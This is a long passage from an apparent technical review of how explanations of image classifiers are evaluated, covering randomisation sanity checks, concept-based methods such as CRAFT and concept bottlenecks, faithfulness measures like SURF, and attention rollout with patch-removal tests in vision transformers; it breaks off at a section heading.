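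The first two columns come from Grad-CAM maps, which favour the new method. The "influence" in its training objective is almost the Grad-CAM formula, so the method trains the same map that the test examines. The highlighted areas also seem to have grown, since they covered 51.2% of the part's box, up from 37.6% for the label-free model, while the overlap score, which penalises excess area, barely changed. A test on the whole dataset with human annotations was more favourable, with 75.8% of parts inside the highlighted area against 59.8%, and an overlap of 35.4% against 29.7%. The new model also did better on the deletion test, which doesn't depend on Grad-CAM, but it kept 79% of its concept score after the part was removed.

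SL-CBM produces its concept maps as part of the prediction, so it needs no Grad-CAM. To evaluate it on CUB, Zhang and colleagues masked each photograph with the concept map, leaving mainly the highlighted area, and recorded the effect on the model's output. This does not test whether the map covers the right body part. The average drop was 4.2%, compared with 7.9% and 6.8% for two earlier models, and the average gain was 10.6%, compared with 2.5% and 9.0%. One of the earlier models did better on a third measure, the share of images whose score rose after masking, with 57.5% against 49.9% for SL-CBM.

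On RIVAL-10, a set of everyday objects and animals with outlined attributes, SL-CBM scored slightly lower than the best earlier model on overlap with the true outlines (16.2 against 17.1). It scored higher on a version of the measure that ignores the parts of the outline the map missed (44.6 against 39.3). This suggests that its maps are more compact but miss more of the attribute. On CUB, replacing predicted concepts with the true ones improved SL-CBM's species predictions but worsened those of the two earlier models.

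Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, built the link between concept and body part into the network. The model has 12 attention queries, one for each part, which gather information from the patches of a frozen vision transformer. A fixed table assigns each concept to one query, so the prediction for "black beak" can only use what the beak query collects. But the table doesn't control where that query collects its information. Without marked positions for each image, the patch with the highest attention weight was within one patch of the right part only 8.0% of the time.

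When training also pulled each query towards the marked positions in about 27 photographs, the figure rose to 52.8%, and with all 5,394 training photographs it reached 70.4%. Species accuracy was 86.4% without this added training, 88.5% with about 27 photographs and 88.9% with all of them, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen little sign of the difference. However, the test measures only attention weights, and Ramachandram did not remove the beak to check whether the beak concepts depend on it.

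## Random networks and random concepts: do the explanations notice?

Comparing a concept with a body part requires the part's position to be marked in the images, and most image collections don't have these marks. Randomisation tests don't need them. A researcher randomises the network or the components of the explanation, then checks whether the explanation changes or scores worse. Some saliency methods fail these tests, as do some measures used to show that concept-based explanations are faithful.

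### Replacing the network's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two randomisation tests, which its lead author ran four years before the hospital-tag study. The parameter test replaced the weights in the top layer of a trained network with random numbers and recomputed its saliency maps, then randomised the next layer down as well, and so on to the bottom. For an Inception network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps and erased everything the network had learned. A variant randomised one layer at a time and kept the rest as trained.

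Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation maps did not change on any of the networks and datasets, and neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several steps of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar to the original. But the rank correlation of the signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, a change that a reader looking only at brightness would miss.

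Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. On the Inception network, its maps had about the same high structural similarity to the originals as maps from the two methods that failed.

In the label test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained small networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks could only guess on new images. Their gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed from those of networks trained on the correct labels. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten zero, so its map would have looked like a sensible explanation even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

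Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no network, and found them very similar. They gave two reasons why a saliency map might reproduce the picture's structure. One is that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies each pixel's value by an average gradient. If a pixel in a digit's stroke has the value 0.9 and the gradient is a random −2, the score is −1.8, which is a strong mark on the map. Black pixels always score 0, so the map shows the digit even when the gradients are noise.

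The other reason is convolution. In a network with one 3 × 3 filter followed by a rectifier and a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the gradient map.

### What passing and failing can prove

A map might also stay the same because it was correct for both the trained and the random network. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so the correct map for a trained network marks the digit, and a random network's map may do the same. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task therefore confounds the test. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since they typically show one centred object.

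Researchers designed three tasks in which the correct map should look different from a random network's map. In the first, a network had to decide whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In the second, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and one network named the digit while another named the added shape. The third put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, and on the last two tasks they also marked the object that decided the label.

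Guided Backpropagation can therefore depend on the learned weights, which weakens the earlier conclusion that it is useless for debugging. But the evidence consists of example maps, and an auditor needs the method to work on their specific task. In the hospital-tag study, Guided Backpropagation wrongly flagged networks that ignored the tag.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the parameter randomisation test to rank methods. When they blurred image patches in the order of each map's scores, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation predicted the effect on the output better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. The randomisation test ranked these two groups in the opposite order.

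Part of the reason is that one of the measures in the 2018 tests was structural similarity. Unrelated noisy maps usually score close to 0 on it, so a method that returned random numbers would pass almost perfectly. Gradient maps resemble noise, which gives them an advantage.

Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact at first. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it, whether the top layers' weights are learned or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases. When Binder and colleagues randomised a VGG-16 network above layer 12, the maps still marked the outline of a fish and left the water unmarked. In a ResNet-34, where skip connections carry activations past each block, even the class scores before and after randomisation were clearly correlated.

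This second objection weakens as randomisation reaches the bottom layers, and Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same even then. The tests are still useful for raising suspicion about a method on a given task, but a larger change under randomisation doesn't mean one map is more faithful than another.

### CRAFT: finding concepts by factorising activations

Researchers can also randomise the explanation itself. Methods that find concepts automatically need this check because no one has chosen or labelled their concepts beforehand. CRAFT (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), a well-known method of this kind, is designed to show both what a network responds to and where.

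The method collects the images that a network assigns to one class, including the wrongly classified ones, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels. It cuts these images into crops, resizes them, runs them through the network and records the activations at one layer. The result is a table $A$ with one row per crop. CRAFT then looks for two smaller tables, $U$ and $W$, whose product comes as close as possible to $A$:

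$$(U, W) = \arg\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A - U W^{\top}\|_F^2 .$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept activation vector, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains. All entries must be zero or positive, so concepts can't cancel each other. Suppose the vectors for two concepts are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0). A crop with activations (4, 3, 2) then contains two units of the first concept and one of the second. For a new image, CRAFT keeps $W$ fixed and solves for the amounts.

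A concept can look incoherent because the network may have blended several ideas by its last layers. In that case, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer to get sub-concepts.

To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amounts in $U$ by random numbers, rebuilds the activations and records how much the class score varies. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is

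$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $Y$ is the class score, $M_i$ is the random multiplier for concept $i$ and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the others. The index is the share of the score's variance that would remain, on average, if every other concept were fixed. If the score is $3M_1 + M_2$ and both multipliers vary evenly between 0 and 1, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If the score is $M_1 M_2$, both indices are 4/7. They add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the two concepts.

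In one example, a ResNet-50 mistook an astronaut on the moon for a shovel. An ordinary saliency map marked the influential area but didn't explain the mistake. The two most influential concepts CRAFT found were "dirt" and "ski pants", which often appear in pictures of people shovelling snow or earth. Fel and colleagues also tested whether explanations helped people predict a network's output on new images, and CRAFT helped significantly in two of three scenarios. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that Sobol indices identified important concepts better than other estimates in deletion and insertion tests on more than 100,000 images.

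### Randomising the explanation

A persuasive set of concepts may still account for little of what the network computes. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), ask whether the output can be reproduced from the explanation alone. They call their measure Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF). Its surrogate, a simple stand-in for the network's last step, predicts the score of class $i$ as

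$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k},$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is how strongly concept $k$ appears in the image and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance for the class. The surrogate has no weights of its own to train. Kumar and Ahuja reason that a person who reads an explanation has to do a similar sum in their head, so a more complicated surrogate would hide the difficulty instead of measuring it.

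SURF then compares the prediction with the network's real output on every class. One metric is the average absolute error in the class scores. The other is half the sum of the absolute errors in the class probabilities, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the network gives "zebra" a score of 4.0 and "taxi" 0.5, and the surrogate gives 3.5 and 1.5. The average score error is 0.75. The zebra probabilities are about 0.97 and 0.88, so the probability error is 0.09. Both outputs rank zebra first, so an error measure based only on the winning class would be zero.

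To test SURF itself, Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations of a ResNet-50 that classifies 101 kinds of object. The perfect explanation was the network's own last layer, with one concept per class. Each concept's direction was the class's weight vector scaled to length 1, and its importance was the vector's original length. The second explanation kept the directions but used random importances, and the third used random directions and random importances. They scored all three with SURF and with two older measures, which came with the concept methods ICE and ConceptSHAP.

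| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's measure, same top class | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| ConceptSHAP's measure, same top class | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| SURF, same top class | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF, probability error | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE's measure could not detect the random importances because it never uses them. It rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them through the network's final layer.

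ConceptSHAP's measure also does not use the importances, and it first trains a small neural network of about a million weights to rebuild the activations. It gave the perfect explanation a score of 9.0% and the worthless one 97.6%. Kumar and Ahuja do not identify the cause of this jump. The average error in the class scores was 168.2 in the random case and 1.97 in the perfect one, so checking the whole output would have exposed the problem. When they trained the small network to match the class scores instead of the probabilities, agreement stayed at about 6% in all three settings, so this version did not separate a perfect explanation from noise either.

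SURF's errors grew with each round of randomisation, as they should. This was partly guaranteed, because the surrogate has the same form as the final layer, which served as the perfect explanation. The check gives stronger evidence against the two poor measures than it does that SURF ranks real explanations correctly. Comparing only the top class is also a weak test, since even SURF's surrogate chose the same class 97.5% of the time with random importances.

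### How CRAFT and six other methods scored

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods, with five concepts per class. ICE also factorises activations, but takes its importances from TCAV. CDISCO uses a different factorisation. MCD represents each concept by several directions instead of one, and HU-MCD adds a segmentation model to find concepts that people can recognise more easily. The sparse autoencoder and ConceptSHAP look for concepts shared by all classes. These are the results on the ResNet-50, with the fully random explanation from the earlier check for comparison:

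| Method | Score error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random explanation | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

CRAFT's errors were about as large as those of random concepts with random importances. Its concepts still carried information, since they predicted the network's top class 90.6% of the time. On two other convolutional networks this figure fell to 51.0% and 8.4%, and the sparse autoencoder again had the smallest errors. Giving CRAFT more concepts either barely improved its scores or made them worse.

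Some of CRAFT's poor result may come from the units. A Sobol index is a share of variance, and its inventors did not propose it as a multiplier in a sum. If the surrogate's scores are all too small, all 101 classes get nearly equal probabilities, and the error is large even when the right class is slightly ahead. But units can't explain all of it, because CRAFT's rank correlation with the true class scores was only 0.068, and a common change of scale doesn't affect rank correlation.

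Kumar and Ahuja blame the way most of these methods find concepts. CRAFT, for example, finds its "zebra" concepts only in images the network classifies as zebras. SURF also tests what those concepts imply for the zebra score of a taxi photograph, a kind of image CRAFT never processed. This test is reasonable for explaining why the network preferred one class to another, but harsh if you only want to know which concepts raised the zebra score in zebra pictures.

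SURF applies only to the final layer, where the network computes class scores with a weighted sum that a linear surrogate can reproduce exactly. Earlier layers are followed by further nonlinear steps, so a linear surrogate would fail there even with perfect concepts. The results therefore don't cover the sub-concepts that CRAFT finds in earlier layers. CRAFT and ICE were also not tested on the benchmark's one vision transformer, because they need non-negative activations.

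### The case against deleting concepts

Most earlier tests of such methods deleted concepts in order of importance and treated a steeper fall in accuracy as a sign of faithfulness. ACE greyed out the pixels, MCD painted over them, and CRAFT set the concept's amount to zero and rebuilt the activations. Kumar and Ahuja reject all of these tests because setting something to zero may not remove the concept and may disturb others. They also argue that the altered images or activations may be too unusual for the network's response to mean much, as with deleted pixels. Other researchers have shown that a network can be modified to behave differently on such inputs, hiding its reliance on an undesirable feature.

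These arguments come from the literature on saliency maps, and Kumar and Ahuja did not test deletion-based measures in their randomisation check. The arguments apply to CRAFT's importance scores as well as to evaluation, since CRAFT computes those scores by changing the amounts of concepts and rebuilding the activations.

But a test without deletion can fail to distinguish correlated concepts. Suppose that the activations for wings and water are equal in every test photograph, and that the network uses only the one for wings. An explanation based on water reproduces every output, so SURF gives it a perfect score. Setting the water activation to zero would reveal the mistake, but only by creating a combination that no photograph produces. FunnyBirds dealt with the need for such unusual inputs by training its networks on birds with missing parts, but this is rarely possible for a network that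 someone else has already trained.

### Minimal sets of concepts

Other researchers continue to build explanations on erasure. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for minimal sets of concepts that decide a prediction. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that preserves the prediction when all other listed concepts are erased, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction.

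Suppose a network answers "ship" as long as its activations contain "harbour", or both "sea" and "mast". The abductive explanations are {harbour} and {sea, mast}, and the contrastive explanations are {harbour, sea} and {harbour, mast}. Erasing any single concept leaves the answer unchanged, so testing one concept at a time would wrongly rule out all three.

The method takes concept directions from CLIP's text encoder and uses a learned linear map to translate between CLIP's activations and those of the network under study. One of its three erasure methods subtracts the part of the activations along the concept direction. If the concept direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the activations are (2, 1), their dot product is 2, so the method subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the concept. To erase several concepts at once, it finds the smallest change that removes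 them and keeps the strengths of the others.

With 200 concepts, there are $2^{200}$ combinations to check. Canizales and colleagues reduce the work by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the network's prediction away from the original. They can then test whether a set of concepts is sufficient in a single run, by erasing all the others and checking that the prediction stays the same.

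They tested this assumption by taking common abductive explanations and restoring up to ten random concepts, one at a time. Depending on the network and class, the prediction held in 52.5% to 99.1% of cases. At the low end, restoring random concepts changed the prediction almost half the time, so those explanations were not strictly sufficient. For contrastive explanations, they prove that the minimal sets are the same without the assumption.

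Their results also include examples of the problem that worries Kumar and Ahuja. SpLiCE, another of the erasure methods, first rebuilds the activations as a sparse mixture of concept directions. On the VGG networks, this step often changed the prediction before any concept had been erased, so the researchers had to drop SpLiCE for those networks. They also restricted the experiments to images whose prediction stayed the same after this kind of rebuilding.

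For most groups of images with the same outcome, ten or fewer concept sets were enough to cover every image. Some of the most common sets were odd. For satellite photographs that CLIP labelled as annual crops, "fairy" alone and "coal" alone were among the top five, and one set for ships combined boat, sausage, wreck and sea. Canizales and colleagues treat irrelevant concepts as evidence of spurious reasoning in the network. The odd names could equally come from the erasure, or from CLIP directions that don't match their words in the other network. Erasing random directions would help to separate these possibilities. If that changed predictions as often as erasing "coal" did, the effect of erasing "coal" couldn't be attributed to the concept it names.

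### Bottlenecks with random concepts

Concept bottleneck models seem to avoid the problem of surrogates, since the class predictor receives only the concept scores. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied models that, like the bird classifier of Aysel and colleagues, use a projection to turn an already trained network's activations into concept scores. They replaced the concepts with random directions.

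When the projection's weights were random, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose with the number of "concepts" and approached that of the original network. Bottlenecks with real concept lists did only slightly better than random ones of the same size.

This happens because enough random projections preserve the original activations. For example, two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, can be combined into two meaningless concepts, $c_1 = a_1 + 2a_2$ and $c_2 = 3a_1 - a_2$. Then $a_1 = (c_1 + 2c_2)/7$ and $a_2 = (3c_1 - c_2)/7$. If the original network scored a class by $a_1 - a_2$, the new classifier can use $(-2c_1 + 3c_2)/7$ and always get the same answer. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that exact recovery is possible when the activations lie in a flat space of $m$ dimensions, there are at least $m$ random concepts and the original classifier is linear. Networks often use far fewer dimensions than they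 have activations, so a modest number of concepts can be enough.

High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a score labelled "yellow belly" has anything to do with yellow bellies. The class predictor does rely on the score, but the score's name may be wrong. VLG-CBM, the most accurate of the three bird models that Jeon and colleagues compared, also had the worst localisation.

To check the names directly, Schmalwasser and colleagues used computer-generated objects with a known shape, colour and texture. They replaced the trained class predictor with the correct rule, which classifies an object as a "red striped square" only if its scores indicate that it is red, striped and square. Unlike the trained predictor, this rule cannot decode the scores in some other way.

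| How the concepts were learned | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained predictor | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| From images of the same kind | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| From very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| From correct labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| From CLIP's labels | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| From an object detector's labels (VLG-CBM) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

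With the trained predictor, all of these models look nearly perfect. With the correct rule, accuracy drops to 21% for the model that learned its concepts from very different images and to 4% for VLG-CBM, while guessing among the 36 classes would give about 3%. VLG-CBM's 85% concept accuracy is weak evidence that it learned the concepts, because each object has only a few of the listed properties and a model can score well by mostly answering "absent". However, the object detector struggled to find these concepts in simple geometric drawings, which look nothing like the photographs it was trained on.

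Random label errors did little harm because they cancel out in training, unlike systematic errors, such as when a labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's activations. The object detector ranked slightly above CLIP because its average correlation was lower (0.142 against 0.152), but the bottleneck trained on the detector's labels did far worse under the correct rule. The two bottlenecks also differ in their training methods, so the comparison isn't clean, but correlation alone is not a safe way to choose a labelling model. Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose training a classifier to tell the concept images apart from the images the model will be used on, which requires no concept labels for the latter. The easier the two sets are to tell apart, the less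 the concepts should be trusted. Across the synthetic collections, this measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors in the concept scores.

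## Attention maps in vision transformers against patch-removal tests

A vision transformer computes attention weights as it makes a prediction, so researchers can build an attention map without a surrogate model or a list of concepts. To check whether the map shows which patches the model relies on, they can remove the highest-ranked patches and see how the output changes.

Doubts about attention as an explanation began with language models. *AnswerMap* (2026), a paper on explaining the answers of models that take in both images and text, traces them to two studies from 2019. Jain and Wallace found that quite different attention weights can yield the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith found that the weights predict the importance of input words only noisily. Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of attention later gained support. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to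 Attention*, cite Bibal and colleagues, who argued that attention may not be *the* explanation but can be *an* explanation. They add that people can learn something from an explanation that is not strictly faithful. Such an explanation is less useful for finding out whether a network relies on a hospital tag.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced for language models, tries to trace the blended tokens of later layers back to the input. It first averages the attention weights of layer $l$ over the heads, which gives a matrix $W_l$. Since each layer adds the result of attention to the token's existing vector, rollout assumes that half of each token carries over unchanged. It then multiplies the adjusted matrices of all $L$ layers:

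$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2} W_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L\, \hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1 ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The class token's row of $R$ is the attention map.

Take a network with two layers and three tokens, in the order class token, patch 1, patch 2. Suppose the first layer has the averaged weights $W_1$, which give the adjusted matrix $\hat{A}_1$:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.4 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.60 & 0.20 & 0.20 \\ 0.05 & 0.55 & 0.40 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.90 \end{pmatrix}.$$

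In the second layer, the class token's weights are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), which become (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) after the adjustment. The class token's row of $R$ is then

0.6 × (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) + 0.3 × (0.05, 0.55, 0.40) + 0.1 × (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) = (0.38, 0.29, 0.33).

In the last layer, the raw attention weight on patch 1 is three times the weight on patch 2, but patch 2 scores slightly higher under rollout because the first layer had already moved much of its content into patch 1's token.

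Rollout ignores the feed-forward networks, the class the network is scoring, and the length and direction of the value vectors. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge making many simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as describing how attention passes content along, not how the tokens themselves change.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout's advantage nearly vanished on a larger model that judged the sentiment of sentences, where they used gradients instead of word replacement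 and found correlations of 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

### Removing patches from both ends of the ranking

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, ran a removal test on the base-size vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They set its 196 patches to zero one at a time, in one run starting with the patch that the map ranks most important and in another starting with the least important. Each run gives a curve that shows how accuracy falls as patches disappear. If the map is faithful, the first curve falls quickly and the second stays high for a long time. The score is the difference between the areas under the curves:

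$$\text{Faithfulness} = \text{AUC}_{\text{least important first}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{most important first}} .$$

Suppose an image has only four patches, and accuracy is 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 as patches are removed from least to most important, and 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 as they are removed from most to least important. With the horizontal axis scaled to run from 0 to 1, the areas under the two curves are 0.70 and 0.30, so the score is 0.40. A random ranking would score about 0, because its two curves would be the same on average.

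Besides ImageNet, the researchers used VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs, and chose images with more than one kind of object.

| Method | ImageNet | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AGCAM | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Rollout beat a random patch-removal order but did worse than the other methods on all three datasets. It did worst on images with several objects, probably because it produces the same map for every class. The relevance propagation method from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) avoids this problem by combining relevance with gradients for one class.

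Su and Luo tuned the settings of BiCAM, their own method, on VOC images that they also reported results on, so its lead of 0.01 to 0.04 over AGCAM deserves some caution. However, the tuning favoured overlap with the objects, and another setting would have raised BiCAM's removal score on VOC to 0.49.

AGCAM and BiCAM combine attention weights with gradients for the class being explained. For each patch and head, BiCAM multiplies the attention weight by the dot product of the patch's value vector and the gradient of the class score. A patch with a weight of 0.6 and a dot product of 0.1 scores 0.06, while a patch with a weight of 0.1 and a dot product of 2 scores 0.20. Attention weights appear to be useful as one factor in an explanation, but are a poor explanation on their own.

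In the paper's localisation results on ImageNet, rollout's maps overlapped more with the annotated objects than relevance propagation's maps did (0.36 against 0.20). However, the network depended more on the patches that relevance propagation picked out.

### Mixed results for rollout elsewhere

Ayyar and colleagues found a much smaller gap on photographs of Mexican buildings, which a vision transformer sorted into four classes. Deleting pixels in the order rollout ranked them gave an area under the probability curve of 0.345, where lower is better. A recent form of relevance propagation scored 0.315 and Grad-CAM scored 0.414. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations between images, which were above 0.15. Rollout may have scored close to the other methods because each picture shows one building, so there is little need to distinguish classes.

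The paper's own method improves on rollout by keeping the heads separate. It multiplies each head's weights through the layers, keeps only the values well above that head's average, and then combines the heads. With class gradients added, it scored 0.282.

Rollout ranked first in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026). A very small vision transformer with rollout had less than half the deletion area of two families of convolutional networks. But this comparison changes both the network and the explanation method. A network that loses confidence quickly when pixels are removed gets a low deletion area even from a mediocre map, so the result is weak evidence for rollout.

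In models that answer questions about images, rollout did about as well as chance. *AnswerMap* greyed out the eight highest-ranked cells of an 8 × 8 grid and counted how many correct answers changed. On questions about text in photographs, 9.5% changed with rollout, 18.8% with the best single attention layer and 36.8% with a method based on relevance, compared with 8.2% for random cells. The paper's own method, which shows the model one strip of the image at a time and asks whether the queried thing is in it, changed 53.4%. On a second set of questions, rollout changed fewer answers than random cells did, 3.4% against 4.5%.

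The network in *CanopyFormer* (2026) marks which pixels of an aerial picture are forest. An extra training objective pulled its attention onto the forest and raised the measured alignment 22-fold, but the attention still did not rank patches by how much the prediction depended on them. The researchers tested this by removing patches in order of attention and comparing the effect with a control that removed forest patches first. Attention that ranked patches by reliance should beat this control, which uses only the forest's location. The ordinary network's attention also failed the test and did little better than a random order. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that neighbouring patches of canopy support the same prediction, so removing one changes little.

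### What the blanks do to the scores

The filler that replaces a removed patch can mislead a network, as in the flatworm example. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out a random half of the patches in ImageNet pictures. A ResNet-50 then predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton" far too often. Its predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first.

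They then tested whether removal tests could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. They used LIME, a method that hides many combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. For each network, they compared its own LIME explanations with those of a retrained copy, those of a different type of network, and random ones. On the ResNet-50, removing the top-ranked regions changed the predictions at about the same rate for all four, because the damage from blanking out regions hid any difference between real explanations and random ones.

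Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they can process fewer tokens than usual. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of the unwanted patches. Each remaining token still carries its position, so the network needs no filler. When they repeated the test of the four explanations with this method on a small vision transformer, the network's own explanation did best and the random one changed few predictions. Su and Luo set patches to zero instead, so their scores may include some damage from the blanks. Comparing the two removal orders probably cancels some but not all of this damage, because important patches tend to sit together, so the two orders leave differently shaped holes.

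The choice of filler can change which method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet-50 with different fillers. The ranking under deletion changed greatly from one filler to the next, and the same happened with a vision transformer. To see why, suppose a linear model's output is $3x_1 + x_2$ and the input is (1, 5). Replacing a value with zero lowers the output by 3 for $x_1$ and by 5 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ ranks higher. Adding random noise of the same size to either value changes the output three times as much for $x_1$, which reverses the ranking.

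Picard and colleagues looked for a filler that removes information and still leaves a natural-looking input, and found that the usual fillers do one at the expense of the other. The network often confidently predicted a class for images made entirely of filler. The insertion test, which starts from such an image, gave more stable rankings, but 80% of its score came from images far from anything the network had seen in training, so stability alone is no reason to prefer it. They propose optimising a filler image for each network to leave the units in its second-to-last layer at zero.

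### Rankings that change with the network

These problems complicate attempts to recommend one method for all networks. In their benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues also computed faithfulness correlation, a common removal score that alters small random groups of input values and checks whether the change in the output follows the map's total for each group. The average scores all fell between −0.07 and 0.09, with a standard deviation between images of about 0.23, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). Each group had 224 values, less than half a percent of the picture, so the outputs may have changed too little for a useful comparison. The researchers limit their conclusion to these settings.

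The pointing game is lenient, but it separated the methods better. The table gives some of the scores. A random point would score about 0.6.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Relevance propagation | – | 0.83 | – | – |
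| Attention rollout | – | 0.64 | – | – |

SmoothGrad had the best average rank over the eight networks, but its lead was statistically clear only over the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input. Grad-CAM ranked first on the convolutional network and the plain vision transformer, but last among the widely applicable methods on EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention to reduce computation. EfficientViT-B2 still produces a 7 × 7 grid, but each cell gathers information from the whole image, and the activations are much more even across the grid than in Swin-B. The correlation between the method rankings on ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

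Grad-CAM++ failed on the plain vision transformer for a different reason. It divides by a sum of higher-order derivatives that can come close to zero when attention links every token to every other. Small changes to the input then produced very different maps. On a measure of this instability, where lower is better, the method scored 17.2, compared with 0.2 on the ResNet-50. Rollout was the most stable method on the transformer, at 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat, so they would change little when the image changed. Its pointing score was barely above chance.

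### Attention on empty background

Outlier tokens dominate the attention maps of many vision transformers, and they tend to sit on patches of plain background, such as sky or wall. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced them to unusually long token vectors in DINOv2, a family of networks that learn from images without labels. In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2.4% of patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. The long vectors appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after the first third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They sat on patches that looked much like their neighbours.

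Linear probes recovered less local information from these high-norm tokens than from normal ones. They predicted a normal token's position in the image with 41.7% accuracy, but a high-norm token's with only 22.8%, and they reconstructed a patch's pixels less accurately from high-norm tokens. High-norm tokens were better for predicting the class of the whole image. On pictures of aircraft types, a single high-norm token gave 79.1% accuracy, against 17.1% for a normal token and 87.3% for the class token.

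Darcet and colleagues concluded that a large network finds patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. This would explain the attention on empty background, such as sky, since the class token needs that information. The attention weights are then accurate about which tokens the class token reads, but the map highlights a patch of sky when the token for that patch holds information about the whole image. Removing the patch from the input may change very little, because the network could presumably store the information in another plain patch.

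### Registers, with and without retraining

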